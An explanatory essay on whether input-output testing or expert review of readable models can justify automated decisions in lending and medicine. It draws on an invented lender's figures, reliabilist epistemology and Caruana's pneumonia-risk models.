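# Why input-output testing alone cannot justify automated decisions, and how far expert intuition can

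## Automated decisions and what it means to justify them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them or whether a court releases them before trial. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives the decision rules from past cases instead of developers writing them by hand. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, lists criminal justice, legal practice, medicine, finance and public administration among the fields where such systems now supplement or replace human judgement. Some of these systems have done harm. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) cites investigations that found unintended and often biased behaviour in systems used for welfare fraud detection, pre-trial release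 and child welfare screening.

An organisation that uses a model to make decisions about people owes them an explanation of why they should accept those decisions. It can test what outputs the model produces for various inputs and publish the results. It can also show experts how the model works and ask whether its rules make sense to them. Whether either approach justifies the decisions depends on what needs justifying.

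### A lender and its model

Northfield is an invented lender, and its figures are invented too. It holds records of 100,000 loans that have ended. Each record contains what the lender knew about the applicant (income, existing debts, missed payments, time in the current job, time at the current address) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A feature is a piece of information about the applicant that the model uses. Northfield's developers set aside 20,000 of the loans and run a learning algorithm on the other 80,000, which are the training data. The algorithm adjusts a formula until the formula's outputs match the outcomes of those loans as closely as possible.

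x stands for an applicant's features and y for the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The finished model is a function f, and f(x) is the applicant's score, which here estimates the chance of default. The 20,000 loans left aside form the test set. The algorithm never used them, so the model's results on them indicate whether it has learned patterns that hold for new applicants or has only fitted accidents of the training data.

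To turn scores into decisions, Northfield must also choose a cut-off, and it refuses everyone who scores above 20 percent. The data does not determine that number. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine one creditor that automatically refuses anyone above 50 percent and a credit union that refers everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. Both could run the same model, yet the creditor would refuse an applicant who scores 52 percent, while the credit union would have a loan officer review the case. Lenders also choose which outcome to predict. Selbst and Barocas note that a lender that wants to maximise profit may train its model on expected profit per applicant instead of the likelihood of default.

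### What testing from outside reports

In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator judges a model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. For Northfield, the evaluator would begin by running all 20,000 loans in the test set through the model, applying the cut-off and comparing the results with what the borrowers did.

| Borrower's actual behaviour | Model would refuse | Model would approve |
|---|---|---|
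| Defaulted (2,000) | 1,300 | 700 |
| Repaid (18,000) | 2,700 | 15,300 |

Northfield's model is right in 16,600 of 20,000 cases, an accuracy of 83 percent. A lender that approved everybody would be right 90 percent of the time, because only one borrower in ten defaulted. *STRIKE* (2026), a study of default prediction, warns that accuracy can mislead wherever one outcome is much rarer than the other. Evaluators therefore count the two kinds of error separately. In credit scoring, the "positive" case is the bad one. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) explains that a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender rejects, and a false negative is a risky one whom it approves. The model catches 1,300 of the 2,000 defaulters, a true positive rate of 65 percent, and rejects 2,700 of the 18,000 borrowers who repaid, a false positive rate of 15 percent.

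Both rates move with the cut-off. A stricter lender catches more defaulters and refuses more people who would have repaid. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, evaluators plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve (AUC):

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. A coin toss scores 0.5. If Northfield's model reaches 0.84, it ranks 84 percent of such pairs correctly. Lenders often restate this as the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, here 68 percent. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) gives 40 percent as the usual minimum target and puts high-performing models above 60 percent, so Northfield's model is good by industry standards.

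The evaluator can then repeat the count within groups. Suppose that among borrowers who repaid, the model would refuse 24 percent of minority applicants and 12 percent of the rest, so a reliable minority borrower is twice as likely to be refused. Among defaulters, suppose it would refuse 68 percent of minority applicants and 62 percent of the rest. The same study uses the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of these two gaps, or 12 percentage points for Northfield.

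Such a gap needs an explanation, which its size alone does not provide. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examined lenders' denials alongside the recommendations of government underwriting software that does not take race into account. The software approved minority applicants less often than white ones. Observable risk factors, such as lower credit scores and higher leverage, explained most of the difference in lenders' denials, and factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points. This finding is evidence against deliberate unequal treatment as the main cause of the gap, but it does not settle whether lenders should rely on risk factors that are so unevenly distributed between white and minority applicants.

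An evaluator can come closer to isolating a cause by changing a single detail of an application and checking whether the output changes. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on real mortgage applications. It varied the signal of the applicant's race and, for comparison, the credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, with the widest disparities among riskier loans. Slides on the experiment, *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks* (Bowen, Price and colleagues), report that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often across 6,000 responses. Lowering the credit score by one standard deviation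 reduced approvals by about half as much.

All this is solid evidence about behaviour, and gathering it didn't require examining the model's internals. But it is limited, because Northfield never found out whether the people it refused in earlier years would have repaid, so its test set contains only people it approved. Bank supervisors do not rely on results alone. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and excludes generative AI, treats the comparison of outputs with real outcomes as one component of validation, alongside continued monitoring and a review of the model's conceptual soundness. That review draws on the design choices, assumptions and selection of data, and an evaluator needs more access than queries provide to examine them.

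### Believing the score and acting on it

If every test comes out well, Northfield has epistemic justification, meaning good grounds for believing that its scores are about right. Normative justification would be good grounds for believing that it is fair and legitimate to refuse people based on those scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call this moral justification and suggest that it may presuppose epistemic justification, because a model with unreliable outputs will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate as well.

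Conversely, reliability does not guarantee legitimacy. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept a higher interest rate than they might otherwise be offered. The prediction is as accurate as before, but the policy is wrong, and one can see that without looking at the model. The Federal Reserve makes a narrower point, warning that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it, though it is concerned with financial loss rather than injustice to applicants.

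Both kinds of justification bear on the choice of what to predict. Nobody can measure creditworthiness directly, so Northfield uses recorded defaults instead. Huang and Grote mention a well-known medical case in which developers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed, although costs may not capture needs adequately. A test against recorded costs would not have exposed the problem, because the model could predict costs very well. For this reason, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* addresses validity (roughly, whether a tool measures what its users take it to measure) as well as reliability.

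### The model and the person

Northfield may have good grounds for using its model and still be wrong about a particular applicant. It would have been wrong about 3,400 people in the test set alone, refusing 2,700 good borrowers and approving 700 defaulters. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish justifying a model, which concerns its use on everyone it might score, from contesting one past decision. The evidence for justifying a model is its track record, and the burden of proof is on developers and institutions to show that it is reliable. When someone contests a refusal, the evidence is the facts about that person, and the decision-subject (the person the lender decided about) has to find the error.

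An explanation can help with an individual case but do little to justify the model. Northfield might tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her income were $5,000 higher. This tells her what to change, but not whether income ought to carry that weight or whether the model works for people like her. The explanations required by American law are limited in a similar way. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a creditor must give specific reasons for a refusal, and may not say only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. But the notice lists only the facts that counted, such as length of employment, and not the rule that made them count. Selbst and Barocas cite a hypothetical from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, in which a scoring system adds up points for eight features. If an applicant misses the threshold by one point, the creditor could truthfully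 give all eight as the principal reason.

Not everyone accepts such a sharp separation. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw (2025) for the opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that every rule drawn from data has exceptions, so a decision-maker should not presume that even a highly accurate rule suits the person at hand. The decision-maker should first take care, in proportion to the possible harm, to rule out that she is an exception. On this account, Northfield's 83 percent, or even 99 percent, would not by itself entitle it to refuse her.

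### Rules that nobody can read and rules that nobody can make sense of

Looking inside a model, rather than only at its scores, can reveal two different problems, which Selbst and Barocas distinguish. One is that the model is inscrutable, meaning that its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot work out how inputs lead to outputs. Their test is whether someone could run the model in their head, at least in part. This is easiest when the model uses few features and the score changes steadily, in one direction and without jumps, as a feature changes. Zerilli describes different degrees of difficulty. A person can understand a simple linear regression, which adds up weighted features, as a whole. A long list of rules is too much to hold in mind at once, but a person can inspect it piece by piece. A deep neural network can't be understood in either way.

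A nonintuitive model rests on a relationship that may be plainly visible but that intuition can't help anyone make sense of. Selbst and Barocas distinguish this from an "unintuitive" result, which surprises people until someone explains it, and a "counterintuitive" one, which is the opposite of what they expected. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast.

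Real lending supplies a better example. Taylor documented a scorecard, from the years after the 1974 Act, that contained this rule:

*Less than six months at the present address: 39 points.*

Anyone can read and apply the scorecard, on which more points meant a better applicant. Applicants who had just moved in received 39 points for time at their address. The award fell to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and it did not return to 39 until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas quote the scorecard to show how complicated a scoring system can become, and the full schedule is hard to summarise. Its first line is clear, but it is still baffling that a lender would prefer someone who has just moved in to someone who has lived there for three years.

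A model must therefore be readable for people to judge its rules by intuition, but readability may not be enough, because simplicity does not help if the rule is strange.

### What are the rules, why these, and are they defensible?

Suppose Northfield's model contained the address rule. Reading the rule would fully answer "what are the rules?", but "why are these the rules?" is harder to answer. Perhaps people who had recently moved had just passed a landlord's checks, or perhaps a clerk had entered zero months whenever an applicant left the box empty. Both explanations fit the rule, and only knowledge of the data and how the developers handled it could decide between them. Whether the rule is defensible is a third question, which depends on how well the rule predicts, but also on whom it disadvantages, what alternatives the lender had and whether time at an address is a proper ground for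 refusing credit.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who call for explanations usually get an answer to the first of these questions and rely on intuition, an untested sense of whether a rule is reasonable, to answer the other two. Three views of justification differ on what should answer those two questions instead, or whether they need answering at all. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues for computational reliabilism, the view that people have good grounds for believing a model's outputs if the process behind them is reliable, even without a survey of its inner workings. On a rival view, experts must see the model's rules and check them against what they know of the field. Selbst and Barocas look for justification in how people made and used the model, and want developers to document their choices so that others can judge them.

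## The view that proven reliability is enough

A person who sees that a door is closed has good grounds for believing it, though she probably couldn't say how her visual system produced the belief. Process reliabilism generalises from cases like this. In its simplest version, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Goldman (1979) first formulated the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* to explain the standards that people already apply to beliefs, not to prescribe new ones. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification, partly because it clarifies how justification relates to truth.

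The rival position, internalism, requires that a person be able to access and state her reasons. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice guessed, yet the expert can't describe the mental process by which she recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues point out that a neural network trained on millions of bird pictures is in much the same position. If it names the right bird nearly every time, its users may believe it without knowing which features of the picture it used.

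Northfield's model can support a belief about an applicant's chance of default, but not the belief that a refused applicant will default. The model would refuse 4,000 people in the test set, and only 1,300 of them defaulted. A loan officer who inferred from each refusal that the applicant would default would be wrong about two times out of three. But if about 30 percent of the applicants who score 30 percent default, and other scores match outcomes equally well, the officer has good grounds for thinking that an applicant with that score belongs to a group in which three in ten default.

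### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Reliabilism is most persuasive in fields where people know more about what works than about why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine is such a field. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The effect of these treatments on patients justified their use.

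Plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those participants developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the others. London accepts that a structural engineer should be able to explain a bridge, since engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate its loads. But he argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, demanding an explanation means putting weaker evidence above stronger evidence.

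London would restrict each model to the tasks for which it has a tested record, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on several datasets, compare it with existing care in prospective trials and keep auditing it after release. Krishnan and, within medicine, McCoy and colleagues similarly argue against requiring explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues also favour rigorous validation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports their warning that explanations generated after the fact create "false hope" by seeming to provide understanding without a reliable basis.

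London also calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because the extra errors harm patients. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, which gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. This is a sensible point about which systems doctors will use, but it does not show that a good record is insufficient grounds for belief.

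The comparison with medicines has a more serious weakness. A drug trial compares people who received the treatment with people who did not, so it measures the effect of acting on a recommendation. A test set, such as Northfield's 20,000 old loans, only measures how well predictions match past outcomes. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would be to let the model decide a random half of new applications, leave the other half to the existing procedure and compare the results. London's argument supports relying on that kind of study much more than relying on an accuracy figure.

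Scientists who use opaque models often have a further safeguard. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that success on held-out data alone does not meet most disciplines' standard of justification. He describes mathematicians who trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from the knot's geometry. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, which persuaded them that the two were connected. They then used the network to find which geometric quantities mattered and formulated a conjecture. The network's accuracy played no part in justifying the conjecture, which needed a mathematical proof.

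Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, are more optimistic about opaque methods but attach a similar condition. Radio telescopes sample a black hole so sparsely that many different images fit the same data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. They argue that astronomers could use machine learning for some of this work, without requiring it to be interpretable, as long as other methods independently check the results. A lender has fewer such checks, since it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

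### Durán's reliability indicators

Computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's principle to algorithms, draws on much more than a record of past results. In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Durán, who developed the view, treats reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Past results are evidence of that propensity, but they can mislead, so people also need other evidence.

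Durán calls these signs reliability indicators. An indicator is any method, measurement, practice or piece of knowledge that gives people reason to think an algorithm is reliable. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which people base on the laws of optics that guided its construction, the training of the person looking through it, and a scientific community that can accept or reject what that person reports.

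Durán's first type of indicator is technical performance. It covers accuracy, error rates, past failures, and how developers collected the data, chose the design and handled faults. Among past failures, he cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The machine's error messages were cryptic, its operators lacked the training to interpret them, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

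The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the algorithm draws on established knowledge. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, used a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that reaches a similar proposal just by finding patterns in data. Researchers would not be justified in believing that version's proposal until they had fitted it into what they knew about the disease and tested the drug in clinical trials.

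The third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, consists of debate, replication and other scrutiny by experts in the field. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. Their objections helped settle for which patients the proposal was sound and how much evidence it needed. None of the three types is sufficient alone. Their weight varies with context, and people may revise them as methods change. Durán leaves open how to rank indicators when they conflict.

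His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of faces correctly, but AUC does not measure that. To check that the network had not merely memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy dropped to 48 percent, so the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

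Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing on this basis that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws, social conditions and contested definitions, and the network had no connection with any research on them. The network passes some tests of the first type but fails those of the second. He adds that transparency would not have helped, because it would be circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it.

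The example supports part of Durán's conclusion. Someone who opened the network and found that it relied on the curve of the mouth would have an excellent reason to reject it, and he concedes in a footnote that defenders of explanation could say so. Both cases depend on background knowledge about crime. The words "however accurate" also create a difficulty for a reliabilist. If knowledge of the field is only evidence that an algorithm will give true outputs, then a long enough record across varied populations ought to make up for not having that knowledge. If such knowledge is a requirement in its own right, reliability is no longer the only thing that justifies belief. Durán treats good performance as necessary but not sufficient, which places him closer to the second position.

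His view therefore gives little support to judging a model by queries alone. One of his indicators is expert competence, which includes the work of physicians and chemists who may not understand the code but who inform, supervise and sometimes test what the programmers build. Another is the choice of data and settings. An evaluator who can only submit inputs and read outputs will see the error rates but miss most of the other indicators.

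### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of opaque models often reply that people who make decisions are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations she built up over years and cannot fully state. She will give reasons if asked, but people can rationalise a decision in many ways after making it, so her reasons may not describe what moved her. An equally qualified doctor might decide differently on the same facts. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, despite robust evidence for them. If patients accept the doctor's judgement, it seems arbitrary to reject a model with a better record because nobody can interpret it.

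In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) answers a version of this charge that concerns changes in advice over time. A human expert can respond to questions about why her recommendation has changed. Her judgement is also less fragile than a model's, whose behaviour can change dramatically after a small change to its training data. People are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. A single model may also affect millions of decisions, far more than one expert does.

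The argument that experts can be questioned is weaker if their answers are partly rationalisation. Still, colleagues can check an expert's answer and point out errors in it. The argument from scale doesn't depend on how well experts know their own reasons. A loan officer's odd prejudice affects only the applicants who come to her desk, while an odd rule in Northfield's model affects every applicant who fits it. The comparison with humans also gives no reason to exempt either people or models from testing. If doctors and loan officers are as opaque as the argument claims, it makes sense to record their accuracy too.

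### Reliable without knowing it

Two imaginary cases in philosophy challenge the idea that reliability is enough. Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. Keith Lehrer described Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that a surgeon implanted without his knowledge. It gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from or checking a thermometer. Many philosophers judge that neither man is justified. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, explains that the clairvoyant matters because, if people withhold the word "justified" from beliefs that a reliable process produced, reliable production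 can't be sufficient for justification.

A loan officer who follows Northfield's scores without knowing of any test of the model is in Norman's position, even if the model is excellent, but Northfield's managers are not if they have seen and understood the test results. The objection therefore does less damage to a requirement of proven reliability than to pure reliabilism, which does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. An organisation that wants applicants to accept its decisions needs to prove reliability, because its private confidence gives them no reason to agree. But if the justification rests on evidence of reliability, its strength depends on how good that evidence is.

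### Reliable over which cases?

Every decision belongs to many classes at once, and a process can be reliable over one class and unreliable over another. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Northfield's model correctly classified 85 percent of the borrowers who repaid, but only 76 percent of the minority borrowers among them. A minority applicant who would repay belongs to both groups. She may also be self-employed, under 30 and new to the area, and each added trait narrows the class until she is its only member and the model has no track record for it.

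The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a process's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This works well except near crude oil, which polarises light more strongly than water does, so the insects land in it and stick. A model can fail in the same way when it is used on a different population from the one it was tested on. Durán suspects that something like this happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its outputs had been well received in the United States, though reporters later found many of IBM's claims inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local clinicians. The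 mismatch doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but it does show that its American reputation was not enough to establish its reliability elsewhere.

No formula determines the right class. An evaluator can choose groups for practical reasons, for example because the law protects them or because errors in them do the most harm, and report the record for each. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because smaller groups have fewer cases and their figures are less certain.

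### When the doctor disagrees with the model

Suppose a specialist examines a patient and chooses one treatment, but a neural network recommends another. She can't question the network about its reasoning. Hatherley uses Krishnan's term, the reconciliation problem, for the question of how much an expert's confidence in her own judgement should change when an opaque model contradicts it. Reliabilism suggests simply deferring to whichever of the two is more reliable.

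Hatherley objects that people seldom know whether the doctor or the machine is more reliable. Studies claiming that the machine did better have typically turned out, under critical scrutiny, to be exaggerated or misleading. Even with sound data, the answer may differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease. An invented example shows how this can happen. A doctor and a model each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients, and later findings establish who was right.

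| Patients | Model right | Doctor right | Cases of disagreement | Model right in these | Doctor right in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual symptoms (900) | 828 | 792 | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| Unusual symptoms (100) | 60 | 80 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| All (1,000) | 888 | 872 | 100 | 58 | 42 |

Because the model is more reliable overall, the simple policy is for the doctor to defer to it every time. She would then be right in 888 cases, a gain of 16, but she would also give up 42 correct diagnoses, most of them in patients with unusual symptoms. If she deferred only for patients with the usual symptoms, she would be right in 908. She needs to know how often the model is right when she disagrees with it, for patients like the one in front of her, and an overall accuracy figure does not contain that information.

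This partly supports the reliabilist, because the better policy comes from a more detailed record, not from an explanation of the model. But 30 disagreements are thin evidence, and many hospitals would have no such record. The doctor may also have noticed a feature that no earlier patient had. Reliabilists commonly allow that strong evidence against a belief can remove its justification even if a reliable process produced the belief, and her observation could count as such evidence. Knowing whether the model had taken the same feature into account would help her judge whether it should.

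*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a model can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Whether it does in practice needs to be tested in experiments with people. It also matters who makes the final decision. Blackman, reviewing the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

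### A record that belongs to the previous version

A model that was reliable when tested can also become less reliable over time. Patients and borrowers change, hospitals replace their record-keeping software, and the model's accuracy declines as its inputs become less like the data it learned from. Developers respond by retraining it on newer data, but then the old test results describe a version that is no longer in use.

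A better average does not mean that every decision improves. Hatherley discusses a measure called the compatibility score, which compares an old version h₁ with an updated version h₂:

C = (cases that both h₁ and h₂ get right) ÷ (cases that h₁ gets right)

Suppose Northfield retrains its model and accuracy on the test set rises from 83 to 84 percent, with a compatibility score of 0.95. The old version judged 16,600 people correctly. The new version corrects 1,030 of the old one's mistakes, but it makes the wrong decision about 830 of the people the old one judged correctly.

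Updates can disorient users. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and receives different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately could also get different diagnoses on the same day. The newer output isn't necessarily better, since extra training data can reduce overall accuracy or worsen results for the group that already fares worst. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Researchers have found that the joint performance of people and models drops sharply after some updates and recovers only as users adjust.

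A reliabilist can require new tests for every version before release, and Durán's account already makes maintenance part of reliability. Such testing is demanding but feasible when updates are occasional. However, a model that learns continuously may never stay fixed long enough to establish a record of reliability.

### Why a reliable score may still be unfair to use

Smart and colleagues accept the reliabilist case for believing a model's outputs but deny that it morally justifies consequential decisions. They argue that people must be able to contest such decisions and that someone must be accountable for them. Their example is a prisoner whose risk score leads to a longer sentence. He can't argue with the model or tell it about extenuating circumstances. The score may be accurate for a group of 10,000 prisoners without explaining why he in particular would be rearrested.

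The same worry applies to human decision-makers, and institutions have developed ways of dealing with it. Courts, hospitals and banks work under rules that let people challenge decisions and seek redress. Smart and colleagues want a similar "wrapper" of human procedures around a model's outputs, and the model's designers would have to test the wrapper as carefully as the model. This gives another answer to the double-standard argument. If people tolerate opaque judges partly because they can appeal against their decisions, equal treatment would include the same right to appeal against a model's decisions.

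Northfield could provide much of this without anyone understanding its model. It could let a refused applicant correct her data, submit facts that the model never considered and ask a named officer to reconsider. But the test results do not require Northfield to do this, and the officer who hears the appeal, much like the doctor, would have difficulty finding a basis for overruling a score with a good record.

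## The view that experts must see the model's rules and judge them

A loan officer who hears an appeal needs some basis for overruling a score from a model with a good record. If she can see the model's rules, she can judge whether they fit what she knows about lending and about the applicant. Defenders of this kind of expert review accept testing, but they argue that a model can pass every test and still contain a rule that would harm people, and that someone who knows the field may spot the rule as soon as she reads it.

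In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. He argued that it was not safe to use on real patients, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. He illustrated the danger with a 1990s pneumonia study.

### A rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in which researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression,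 a simple method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

The researchers also tried a system that produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read what it had learned, including this:

*If the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of dying from pneumonia is lower.*

The models learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors would expect. They learned this from a real pattern in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain, without a citation, that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Asthmatics are still in much greater danger if hospitals don't admit them.

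The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same patients. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They worried more about dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a neural network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

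An invented example shows why a test set would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 1,000 asthmatic patients all went to intensive care and 50 of them died, but 250 would have died at home. A model that gives such patients a 5 percent risk of death matches the records exactly, and it would also match the records of later patients from the same hospitals. But if a hospital used the prediction as a reason to send these patients home, it would take away the treatment that kept their risk that low. Removing the asthma rule would probably make the model's advice much safer, while making its test results slightly worse.

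Reading the rule exposed the danger before anyone acted on the rule. London's preferred test, a trial of the model in use, could have revealed the same danger, but only through the deaths of patients sent home because of the model's predictions. Caruana and colleagues also point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

### Reading and repairing a model

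Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each of them by 46 features, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory results and findings from a chest X-ray. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred method was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

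log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ sⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ sᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each sⱼ is a curve that gives the points a feature adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. Each sᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The starting value β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Since the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can examine each one on its own graph. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs.

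The team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using a much larger dataset. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees, which makes them hard to read.

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
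| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M found the asthma pattern again. This time, doctors could see it on a graph and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They could also see that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, two patterns the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating this possibility before changing the model.

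The graph for heart rate also looked odd, barely changing between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The team found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero for everyone whose heart rate seemed normal, and 91 percent of patients had a zero. Northfield's address rule could have come from the same practice.

But reading a graph doesn't establish the reason for its shape. Risk jumped at about age 67, perhaps because retirement had changed people's activity or health insurance. It jumped again at 86, either because doctors treat very old patients differently or because of an accident in fitting the model. Caruana and colleagues could not tell which was right. They warn against reading the graphs as evidence of causes, since adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change some of the other features' graphs.

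Experts' assumptions can also make a model worse. For the original project, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The experts were more useful for questioning what the model had learned than for setting its input ranges in advance.

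### Rudin's case for models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She objects to these post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces once the model is finished. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader may not know which. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually much less accurate, at least when the data consists of meaningful features like those in a medical record or a loan application.

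The pneumonia results support her on accuracy, since the GA2M did better than both kinds of tree-based model. The comparison leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, so it doesn't show that the GA2M beat them. According to Caruana and colleagues, those networks had outperformed logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the GA2M did. Still, a hospital would lose very little accuracy by using a model that doctors could check.

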